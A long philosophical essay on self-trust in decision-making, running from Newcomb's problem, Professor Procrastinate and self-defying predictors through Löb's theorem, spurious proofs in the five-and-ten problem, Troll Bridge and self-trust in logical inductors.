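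Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Belief in Belief* takes the idea of believing that one believes something from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and applies it to a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When a visitor goes to look, the man says the dragon is invisible. The summary in *Seq Rerun Belief in Belief* allows that he may honestly believe that he believes in the dragon. But he knows in advance which test results he will have to explain away, so part of his mind expects an empty garage. One reader of the post observes that a real believer would be curious whether a carbon dioxide meter could detect the dragon's breath.

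The same kind of test would work on the self-described one-boxer. If he has already decided how to spend the extra thousand, he expects to take both boxes. He thinks his reasoning led to D=1, but the reasoning that guides his expectations and actions led to D=2. This is a failure of access, because he credits himself with a conclusion he hasn't reached.

According to the essay, anyone who hopes to leave with $1,001,000 should ask whether people can choose what to believe. It calls this a question about "doxastic agency", or control over one's beliefs, and says that it doesn't belong to decision theory. It also argues that, with a perfect predictor, the player has no decision left to make once the predictor has scanned her brain. She made her decision when she last thought about such problems, and picking up the boxes merely carries it out.

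The essay is right that the plan for winning $1,001,000 depends on what minds can do. But even if everyone agreed that nobody can choose a belief, evidential and causal theorists would still disagree about which boxes to take. The essay avoids that dispute only by denying that the player still has a choice, but being predictable doesn't show that she has none. Hieronymi describes someone whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend and agrees that she will, but she still has to think it through and decide.

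The essay also infers too much from the man's act. It compares a real belief in one-boxing to a belief in relativity, which nobody could give up for an extra $1,000. But a person can act against a belief without giving it up. The man may have sincerely believed that one-boxing was correct and still given in to temptation when he saw the money. A perfect predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the empty box shows only that his act was predictable.

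In another of the essay's stories, a player has good reason to stop trusting her conclusion. The predictor has scanned her brain but can't foresee how other people will influence her afterwards. She promises to do whatever two friends advise if they can agree, although one is a one-boxer and the other a two-boxer. They agree that she should take both boxes, because the decision is now theirs and the predictor knows nothing about them. She knows that her earlier conclusion no longer indicates what she will do, so she should disregard it under the calibrated reading, on which an agent's confidence should match its reliability.

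### A record of broken resolutions

Most people who doubt their own conclusions do so because of their track record. In the standard example, from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he agreed and wrote the review on time, second best if he declined, and worst if he agreed and never delivered. He is able to write it, but he knows that if he agrees, he will keep putting it off. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* gives the general form of such cases, in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the person would do it badly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) uses the example of someone invited to a former partner's wedding who could behave pleasantly but would get drunk and ruin the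 day.

As philosophers usually tell the story, the professor concludes that he *should* write the review and that he *won't*. He believes both conclusions, so he doesn't disbelieve his own reasoning. His case tests the postulate only if his reasoning ends with "I will write it". Suppose that it does, because he has just resolved to write the review, and that he has kept 12 of his last 20 resolutions.

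Under the calibrated reading, his trust should then be about 12/20, or 0.6. With only 20 cases, his true reliability could still be 0.5 or 0.7. If he began by treating every degree of reliability as equally likely, the standard rule for updating would give (12 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.59. This conflicts with the strict reading, under which his trust must be at least 0.99. His record rules out reliability that high. If he were 99% reliable, the chance of his breaking eight or more resolutions out of 20 would be less than one in 80 billion.

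The figure of 0.6 also depends on which resolutions he counts. Suppose 14 of the 20 were projects lasting months, of which he finished six, and the other six were single acts, such as posting a letter, all of which he performed. Taking one box is much more like posting a letter than like writing a review. By the same updating rule, his trust should be (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.875, for a single act, and (6 + 1)/(14 + 2), or about 0.44, for a long project. A person can therefore be rightly suspicious of his New Year's resolutions and fairly confident about which box he will pick up. Still, six successes don't justify a credence of 0.99, which would require 98 successes without a failure under this rule.

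In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's trust were 0.6 after either conclusion, less would be at stake in choosing between the conclusions, but neither theory's verdict would reverse. The professor's record is therefore a counterexample to the strict reading as a general requirement of honesty, but it does much less to weaken the arguments that use the postulate.

### Whether a doubter has made up his mind

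A defender of the strict reading could answer that a man who gives himself only a 60% chance of writing the review hasn't really decided to write it. Berislav Marušić, whose marathon cases came up in Vavova's argument, holds a similar view. He thinks that when it is up to someone whether he does something, he should settle whether he will do it by considering the reasons for doing it. Settling it from his record would be "epistemic evasion", because it treats something that is up to him as if it weren't. On this view, having good reason to write the review allows the professor to believe that he will write it, whatever an onlooker would bet.

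In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White answers Marušić with the case of someone who is thinking of calling her mother on Mother's Day. A kind conversation would be best, an email second best, and a call in which she says something cruel worst. She knows from experience that she will probably say something cruel. White argues that in predicting this, she admits that a decision made before the call can't settle whether she will be cruel, but she doesn't deny that she will choose her words during the call and be responsible for them.

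Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If she has stayed kind in 12 of her last 20 calls, calling has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and she should send the email. If she followed the strict reading and trusted her resolution to be kind at 0.99, calling would appear to be worth 9.7, and her mother would suffer most from that overconfidence. Calling is better than emailing only if she is more than 80% likely to stay kind.

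Marušić also assumes that nobody can rationally intend to do something outright while believing there is a good chance he won't. White grants this for the sake of argument. If D stands for an intention of that kind, the professor never reaches D, so the strict reading places no requirement on him and his reasoning gives him no evidence about whether he will write the review. If D stands for the last line of his reasoning, he reaches it and then doubts it. The objection changes what counts as a conclusion, but it doesn't justify a credence of 0.99 that he will write the review.

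An agent who doubts that he will follow through need not give up. White imagines a man, Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably turn round and leave without saying a word. Confessing may be important enough that he should go in anyway.

### What a person may do with the prediction

White thinks some uses of such predictions are illegitimate. In his main example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while it will get a laugh. His prediction may be as accurate as that of the daughter who emails her mother, and he too avoids the outcome he ranks last, but he seems to be using his weakness as an excuse.

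White explains the difference by comparing the reasons for the second-best course with the reasons for the best one. The daughter emails to avoid hurting her mother, and a kind call would also have served that aim. Pierre tells the secret for a laugh, which was always a reason *against* keeping quiet, but loyalty to his friend outweighed it. Under White's "anti-opportunism constraint", a predicted failure can't make such a reason count again. But Pierre could legitimately tell the secret now if he expected otherwise to blurt it out later, when it would do his friend more harm.

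White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to give up smoking. She keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse, and a new pack would cost her $10. Saving money is compatible with giving up, so the constraint doesn't rule out her reasoning. But throwing the pack away would help her succeed, and White is inclined to think that an agent should give special weight to acts that support her resolve.

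Hieronymi agrees with much of this. She distinguishes the question of *whether I will* do something, which a person answers from evidence, from the question of *whether to* do it, which a person answers from reasons for and against. Each answer gives a view of the person's future, and in Professor Procrastinate's case the two views conflict. She thinks it would be irresponsible for him to ignore the prediction and just strengthen his resolve, and that he would do better to decline the review. She treats his unreliability as a familiar kind of weakness of will, and sees no bad faith in planning around it.

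One of her examples shows that an accurate prediction can contradict a person's current decision without any harm. A woman pays neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. Shortly before 7:30 she notices the dreary weather and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes.

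Hieronymi and White differ over what is wrong with Pierre. White objects to his attitude towards his own flaw, because Pierre treats his disloyalty as a stroke of luck that lets him enjoy the laugh. Hieronymi objects to the reasons he acts on. Pierre thinks amusement would be a poor reason to betray his friend next month, yet he betrays him today for the same kind of reason. She points out that Pierre would also be reasoning from his own weakness if he spoke early to limit the damage, and there would be nothing wrong with that. Her explanation seems simpler, since it doesn't require a separate rule about attitudes to one's character. Both explanations restrict what Pierre may do because of his prediction, without requiring him to be more confident of his loyalty than his record justifies.

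A one-boxer might reason like Pierre: "I'll probably grab the thousand anyway, so I may as well take it." White accepts Spohn and Levi's point that an agent's probability of choosing an option is no reason for or against choosing it in the same deliberation. The one-boxer's doubt about herself therefore affects what she should expect to find in the opaque box, but it doesn't give her a reason to take both. Evidence that an agent is unreliable narrows the postulate to the calibrated reading, and the calibrated agent still has to choose on other grounds.

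### An agent that defies its own predictions

The professor can be right about himself if he sets his trust at 0.6, because his estimate doesn't change how often he keeps his resolutions. For some agents, though, the estimate changes the act. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy and a test subject, Bob, who likes to rebel. If Bob is told that he will do something with a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he is told a lower probability, he does. The machine predicts Bob well until the researchers show him its prediction. Askell adds that Bob could be both the machine and the rebel, if he is good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts.

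It matters a great deal whether such an agent defies its conclusion or its final belief about what it will do. Suppose it always does the opposite of its conclusion, and knows this. It concludes "one box", expects to take both, and takes both. It should have zero trust in its conclusions, which violates the strict reading but satisfies the calibrated one. Its final belief about its act is true because it defies only its earlier conclusion.

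The serious difficulty arises when an agent defies its *final* belief, whatever that is. Let x be the credence it ends up with that it will take one box, and let f(x) be the probability that it takes one box when it has that credence. Its credence is correct only if

f(x) = x

No definite prediction satisfies this equation, since f(1) is 0 and f(0) is 1. Intermediate credences also fail under Bob's rule. He is certain to take one box at 0.49 and both at 0.50, so his probability of one-boxing jumps from 1 to 0 without matching his credence.

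A rebel can predict itself if its behaviour changes gradually with its credence. Suppose f is continuous, so that a small change in credence makes only a small change in the probability of the act. Since f(x) is above x at x = 0 and below x at x = 1, the two must be equal somewhere in between, and the credence at that point is correct. An agent with Bob's abrupt rule can also have a correct credence if it randomises at the threshold.

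| Probability of taking one box, given credence x | Correct credence |
|---|---|
| 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| 1 if x is below 0.5, 0 if it is above, and a fair coin toss at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − x | 0.5 |
| 1 − x² | 0.618 |

The coin's probability of selecting one box must equal the threshold. If the agent switched at 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would need to take one box with probability 0.7 when its credence was exactly 0.7.

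Both solutions require the agent to randomise. An agent that never randomises takes one box with a probability of either 0 or 1, and a continuous f that has only those two values must be constant. The agent would then do the same thing whatever it predicted, so it would not be a rebel. These solutions don't refute Askell's claim that free agents are not always predictable, because that claim explicitly excludes agents that choose at random.

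An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin has an honest credence about its act, but randomising also changes its position in Newcomb's problem. Under Nozick's rule against randomising, the opaque box will be empty, so the agent can expect only $500. Without that rule, even the best possible predictor would be right only half the time, which is below the 0.5005 accuracy at which the evidential rule starts to favour one-boxing.

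### When defiance makes the problem badly posed

Askell presents the difficulty as a conflict between three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** the rebellious process actually runs with the predictor's output as its input.

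At least one of the postulates must be false. Askell notes that people usually respond to such puzzles by rejecting either Prediction or Rebellion. For the halting problem, they reject the counterpart of Prediction, because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For the time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather, they reject the counterpart of Rebellion.

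Askell thinks that denying Rebellion might be defensible for self-prediction. If Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between forming an intention and acting on it, he can never rebel against his own predictions. But this argument assumes the accuracy that Bob's rule seems to prevent. An agent that is always right about its final act can't also always defy its final belief, so a modeller has to choose which of the two to describe.

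James Joyce calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", and says the same about reasoning from an act's being unlikely. Askell replies that it needn't be a fallacy for someone who enjoys proving predictions wrong. That seems right, but the agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about money. If it defies its own predictions, it must do so from fixed habit or by design, because enjoying the defiance would change the payoffs.

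An agent with such a habit can still face a well-defined Newcomb's problem. Suppose it never randomises, always ends its deliberation with a credence of 0.5, and follows Bob's rule, so that it takes both boxes. A predictor that understands the agent can predict this and leave the opaque box empty, just as the machine can predict Bob when he doesn't see its output. The agent fails the calibrated reading because its credence in its own act is wrong, and it is too uncertain to have the trust that the strict reading requires. But the predictor is reliable, the contents of the box are fixed, and the dominance argument for two-boxing still applies.

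Newcomb's problem becomes badly posed if the agent can reproduce the predictor's reasoning. Working out what the predictor foresaw then has the same effect as seeing the machine's output, and the agent does the opposite. The predictor is supposed to be reliable, but with this agent it can't be. To avoid the contradiction, a modeller would have to limit what the agent can work out about itself, remove its habit of defiance, or give up the predictor's accuracy.

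## Programs that prove facts about their own choices

A program that has a copy of its own source code can sometimes prove what it will do, whereas people who doubt their own conclusions can consult only their memories and habits. The program's reasoning consists of proofs in a formal system, so it has concluded D=1 when it has proved that it will take one box. The program is a stricter test of self-honesty than a person is, because it can't prove a statement without believing it.

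### Newcomb's problem in three lines

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program, U, that works out the payout. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance.) U runs the agent's program, A, which returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. In words, U does the following:

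1. Put $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run A. If it returns 1, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise, leave that box empty.
3. Run A again. If it returns 1, pay out the opaque box. Otherwise, pay out both.

The second line is the prediction and the third is the choice. The predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own program, which gives the same answer every time.

To find out what one-boxing pays, the agent supposes that A returns 1. The second line then puts the million in the opaque box and the third pays it out. If A returns 2, the opaque box is empty and the payout is $1,000. The agent has now proved two statements:

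A=1 → U=1,000,000

A=2 → U=1,000

The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense, which counts a statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. Neither proof depends on what is inside A, so the agent doesn't need to know what it will do. If its rule is to prove a payout for each act and choose the act with the highest payout, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

A causal theorist would object that supposing A=1 changes the result of both runs. The causal calculation varies only the third line, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead as usual. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski classes proof-based agents with evidential ones because they evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. That seems right. The agent takes one box because of how it compares acts, and it has not yet used any conclusion about what it will do.

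### Löb's theorem and trust in advance

Write Prov(X) for "the agent's formal system can prove X". An agent that trusted its reasoning completely would accept every statement of the form

Prov(X) → X

This is a schema, a template that produces the statement "if I can prove X, then X is true" for each X. Logicians call a system *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. All instances of the schema are true of a sound system, so it seems harmless for the system to assert them.

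The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it isn't. Löb's theorem states that if a sufficiently strong system proves Prov(X) → X, it also proves X. The theorem relies on three facts about provability, which the course notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* call the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

- If the system proves X, it proves Prov(X).
- The system proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, so is Y.
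- The system proves that if X is provable, then Prov(X) is provable too.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be a sentence that the system can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Now suppose that the system proves Prov(X) → X. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable as well, since the two are equivalent.
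2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable.
3. Putting these together, X is provable.
4. Whatever X says is true if X is provable, by the starting assumption. So if L is provable, X is true.
5. That last sentence is equivalent to L, so the system has just proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by the fourth step, X is true.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-step version in symbols. If a system proved every instance of the schema Prov(X) → X, it would prove every X, including "0 = 1". A consistent system can therefore prove Prov(X) → X only for statements it already proves. When X is "0 = 1", Prov(X) → X amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. The result is then Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency.

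Self-honesty seems to need much less than the whole schema, since it concerns only the agent's conclusions about its own act. In Newcomb's problem, the strict reading requires two instances:

Prov(A=1) → A=1

Prov(A=2) → A=2

But if the system proves both of these statements, then by Löb's theorem it also proves both A=1 and A=2, which is a contradiction. So a consistent program can't have the strict kind of trust even in these two conclusions. Both statements are true if the program's system is sound, but the system can prove at most one of them.

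The agent still has access to its own proofs. By the first of the three conditions, whenever it proves that it will take one box, it can also prove that it has proved this. If its system is sound, it never concludes that it has proved something it hasn't. It also believes every conclusion it reaches, because for this agent believing something means proving it. But it can't prove beforehand that it will be right whichever conclusion it reaches.

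Ahrenbach finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The most common logic of belief assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction and that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", Löb's proof shows that it believes a contradiction. A combined logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann has the theorem that an agent believes "if I believe X, then X is true". With self-referential sentences added, that agent believes everything. Ahrenbach argues against banning such sentences, because people understand them and game theorists use them to define common knowledge, and instead proposes two logics with weaker axioms.

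These results apply to agents that accept every logical consequence of their beliefs. People don't, so a person can say "I generally trust my own reasoning" without being committed to believing that 0 = 1.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Suppose a programmer writes A to search for a proof that A=1, take one box if it finds one, and take both otherwise. If the search is long enough, the source code guarantees that Prov(A=1) → A=1. By Löb's theorem, A=1 is then provable, so the program finds the proof and takes one box. If the programmer swaps the two acts, the program takes both boxes by the same argument. Each program's prediction about itself is correct and self-fulfilling, like the decision-prediction fixed points discussed earlier, and the programmer selects the fixed point by choosing which proof the program searches for.

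*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies this to FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but the two programs always cooperate, provided that each can search far enough. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

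In the *five-and-ten problem*, the same mechanism leads an agent that wants as much money as possible to take a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the agent has the source code of both itself and its environment, and it searches for a proof of what each bill would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and end up with $10.

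Let S be the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0", which in symbols is

(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0)

The agent's system can reason about S as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the agent will find a proof of it.
2. According to S, the 5 yields more, so the agent will take the 5.
3. The environment will then pay $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent will not take the 10, so "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" has a false "if" part and is also true.
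5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

Löb's theorem now yields S itself. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 bill. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but its claim that taking the $10 bill yields nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take that bill.

### What the argument assumes about the search

If S is provable, the agent will find a proof only if it searches for long enough. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* writes the argument out in symbols and asks whether it is valid. For a search with a fixed limit, "provable" has to mean "provable within the limit", and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover that case. A commenter on *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* acknowledges that the argument gets "a bit more finicky" here and refers to Andrew Critch's work on a version of the theorem for bounded resources.

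The agent's code also treats the two bills differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. If it looked for a proof in favour of the $10, the same circular reasoning would lead it to the better bill. An agent that treated the bills more equally might look for any proof about what they yield, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10, because the proofs that each bill yields its face value are very short.

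An honest proof can easily lose the advantage of being shorter than a spurious one. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers an environment that runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the $10. An honest proof about the $10 has to follow the whole computation, while a spurious proof only has to show that the agent won't take the $10. The spurious proof may therefore be much shorter, and an agent that tries short proofs first would then find it first. If the computation ended in a payout of $0, the agent would make the right choice for a spurious reason.

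In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives its proofs from another program and checks that they are valid. The other program looks for a proof that the worse act is best. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program passes it to the agent, which finds no mistake and takes the worse act. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threatened this kind of agent.

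The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. It takes both boxes if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes one box. If the statement is provable, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes for this reason.

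These agents are fully honest with themselves. S is true, the agent believes S because it proved it, and it acts on its reasoning. Its mistake is to use S to compare the two bills. Someone who asks what would happen if she took the $10 wants to know what she would get by taking it, and an answer that is true only because she will leave the bill on the table doesn't tell her that.

Adding a little doubt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jeffrey's ratifiability test needed a small chance of a slip so that conditional credences would be defined, but a defined credence can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. Its estimate of the value of going right is therefore well defined but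 very low. If that estimate is why it keeps going left, it will never learn what is on the other path.

An agent could be made to try each act occasionally, but these experiments can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who wouldn't steal. The applicant might get away with an unpredictable, one-off theft, but wouldn't be hired if they were the sort of person who steals. Stealing at random would therefore teach the applicant little about the result of stealing as a policy.

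People don't seem to have this problem. A person asked what would happen if he took the $5 might say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", and still take the $10. Strange beliefs about an option do no harm as long as he is right to reject it.

### Threatening to do the opposite

A spurious proof works by showing that the agent won't perform some act. Slepnev's halting-oracle model, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov, prevents such proofs from arising. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a given program will eventually stop. The agent can ask it whether a search for a proof would ever succeed, and so find out whether any given statement is provable in a formal system F. It then follows three steps:

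1. If F proves that the agent will not perform some act, perform that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a payout u such that F proves A=a → U=u. If there is no such payout for some act, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest payout.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. If F proved that the agent wouldn't take one box, the agent would take one box and the theorem would be false. A sound system proves nothing false, so if F is sound, it never proves that the agent won't perform an act. The agent never has to carry out its threat. (Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make F inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make F unsound.)

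In Newcomb's problem, F proves from the code of U that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. It can't also prove a different payout for either act, such as A=1 → U=42. One run of U can't pay out both 42 and 1,000,000, so F would then have proved that A isn't 1, and the agent would have taken one box at the first step. Each act therefore has exactly one provable payout. The agent reaches the third step, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

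The same argument shows why the agent doesn't fail the five-and-ten problem. F proves that taking the 10 yields 10. If F also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent would then take it.

Slepnev presents this as optimality relative to F, meaning that if F proves some act is best, the agent performs it. His earlier model searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and the decision problem did not determine that length. Without a limit, the search might have stopped at a spurious proof. With the oracle, F cannot prove what the agent will do, so "best" has a definite meaning even though the agent's choice is fully determined.

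The drawback is that the agent doesn't know its own choice. If F proved that the agent would take one box, it would also prove that the agent wouldn't take both, and the agent would then take both, contradicting the proof. The same applies to a proof that it would take both, so F proves neither. This result resembles the crowding-out thesis, which denies that a deliberating agent should predict its own act, but here the reason is that a proof about the act would change the act. The agent is like the rebels who defy their own predictions, except that it never has a prediction of its choice.

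An outsider who assumes that F is sound can easily deduce that the agent will take one box. The agent can't follow that reasoning within F, because F doesn't prove its own soundness. This removes one reason to suspect that Newcomb's problem is badly posed, since the predictor can know what the agent will do even if the agent can't reproduce the prediction. In terms of self-honesty, however, the agent is far from trusting, because it is built to do the opposite of whatever it concludes about its act. It chooses well because it never reaches such a conclusion.

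The model also needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has. If the predictor made random mistakes one time in a hundred, F would prove no definite payout for either act, and the agent would give up at the second step. Slepnev adds in a comment that acts without provable payouts often occur in games between non-identical players, and he doesn't claim to have a good solution for those.

### Troll Bridge

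Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a case in which avoiding spurious proofs leads to a new kind of bad reasoning. An agent gets utility 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying on its own side, and −10 if a troll under the bridge blows it up. The troll does so if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and the agent's formal system is inconsistent. That system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe.

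The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for each act, and stays put in a tie. It then reasons about itself:

1. Suppose that I cross, and suppose that I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something better, so I have also proved a different payoff for crossing.
3. My system has then proved two payoffs for something I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
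4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove outright that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has the same structure without the troll. The risky act yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the safe act yields 5.

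Demski doesn't object to the agent's caution, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own system consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it is odd that the agent has proved the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It treats crossing as evidence of a hidden fault in itself, much as the smoker with the suspect gene treats smoking as evidence of cancer. In both cases, avoiding the act doesn't remove the fault.

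One reader of the post thinks the reasoning is sane. The reader argues that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies with an analogy from chess. A player judging a move has to work out what would follow on the board. She shouldn't reason that she would have to be mad to play it and would therefore blunder for the rest of the game. That reasoning could lead her to reject a good move merely because she was already inclined to reject it. The reply is persuasive about how to compare acts, but it doesn't show that the agent in this version could have justified crossing.

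A probabilistic version makes the error plainer. The agent now assigns probabilities, with 0 for anything its logic refutes, and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. To keep its conditional probabilities defined, it also crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has a lower expected payoff than staying, so the agent would cross only if it had assigned crossing a probability of 0. If it did cross, the bridge would therefore blow up. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing yields −10.

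If the agent put the risk of an inconsistency at 1 in 1,000, the expected value of crossing would be 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The agent never calculates this, because it has already proved what will happen if it crosses. Even if the payoff from the explosion were −0.000001 instead of −10, it would still not cross, and would give up a likely gain of 10.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes an agent that learns from repeated crossings and occasionally acts at random, facing a troll that also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and never deliberately crosses again.

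All the versions depend on something like Slepnev's first step, which makes the agent do whatever it is sure it won't do. Demski sees a dilemma, since dropping this rule would bring back the much more common problem of spurious proofs. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that sensible agents might have to fail at it. The troll is an unusual threat because it punishes the agent for a defect in its logic, but the case shows that an agent can also be harmed by distrusting itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent trusts a proof it should have set aside, whereas on the bridge it can't rule out that its own reasoning is broken and takes an ordinary act as a sign that it is.

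### Trusting one's future confidence

Some of this trouble comes from treating belief as proof. A reasoner that holds beliefs with probabilities can trust itself a good deal without asserting that everything it believes is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes such reasoners, called logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own program, and revises them day by day as it thinks and new proofs come in. Its probabilities work like market prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and no efficient trading strategy can exploit them indefinitely.

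A logical inductor gradually acquires something close to access. If it currently has a credence between 0.6 and 0.7 in some statement, it learns to be almost certain that its credence lies in that range, with an error that shrinks towards zero over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, then asks what trust would amount to. In place of "if I prove X, X is true", it considers the condition

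Cr_now(X | Cr_later(X) > p) ≥ p (approximately)

If the reasoner learns that it will later be more than 95% confident in X, it should now be at least about 95% confident in X. This is close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but it sets a minimum instead of an exact value.

A weaker condition, that the reasoner's present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later, is not enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner is 50% confident in X and expects to find out tomorrow whether X is true, but then to react insanely and become certain of the opposite. The average of its expected credences is 0.5, which matches its present credence, yet it doesn't trust its later self.

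But the stronger condition can't hold for every statement either. Let Y be the statement "tomorrow my credence in Y will be less than 0.95". If the reasoner learns that its credence in Y will be above 0.95 tomorrow, it knows that Y is false, so its credence in Y today should be near 0, not 0.95 or more. The information about tomorrow's credence is precise enough for today's reasoner to judge Y more accurately than tomorrow's reasoner will.

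Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore blur the information. They replace the sharp test "is the later credence above p?" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width δ. With p at 0.95 and δ at 0.01, the two tests compare as follows:

| Later credence in X | Sharp test | Gradual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.949 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.951 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.955 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.970 | 1 | 1 |

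Let W be the gradual weight, and let T be 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. With E_now for the reasoner's present expectation, the self-trust theorem states that, in the long run,

E_now(T × W) ≥ p × E_now(W) (approximately)

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that its later credence will be 0.97, a 20% chance that it will be 0.955, and a 30% chance that it will be well below 0.95. The expected weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The theorem requires the reasoner to expect cases where X is true to contribute at least about 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 of that 0.6. So the reasoner expects its later confidence to be right about as often as that confidence implies.

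The liar-like statement Y no longer causes trouble, because a logical inductor's credence in it converges to 0.95. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to a friend who owns a brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that you will assign less than 80% to this very claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you became confident that you would, your credence would be above 80% and the claim would be false, but if you became confident that you wouldn't, your credence would be low and the claim would be true. Your credence moves back and forth until it is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show. A credence that close to the threshold has a gradual weight of almost 0, so the statement hardly counts for or against self-trust.

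For an agent in Newcomb's problem, X could be "I will take one box". Supposing that it will later be more than 95% confident of X, the agent should be roughly that confident of X now. This is closer to the calibrated reading of self-honesty than to the strict one, because it requires only that the agent be right about as often as its confidence implies. As with Reflection, the agent must also expect its conclusion to show up in its later credence.

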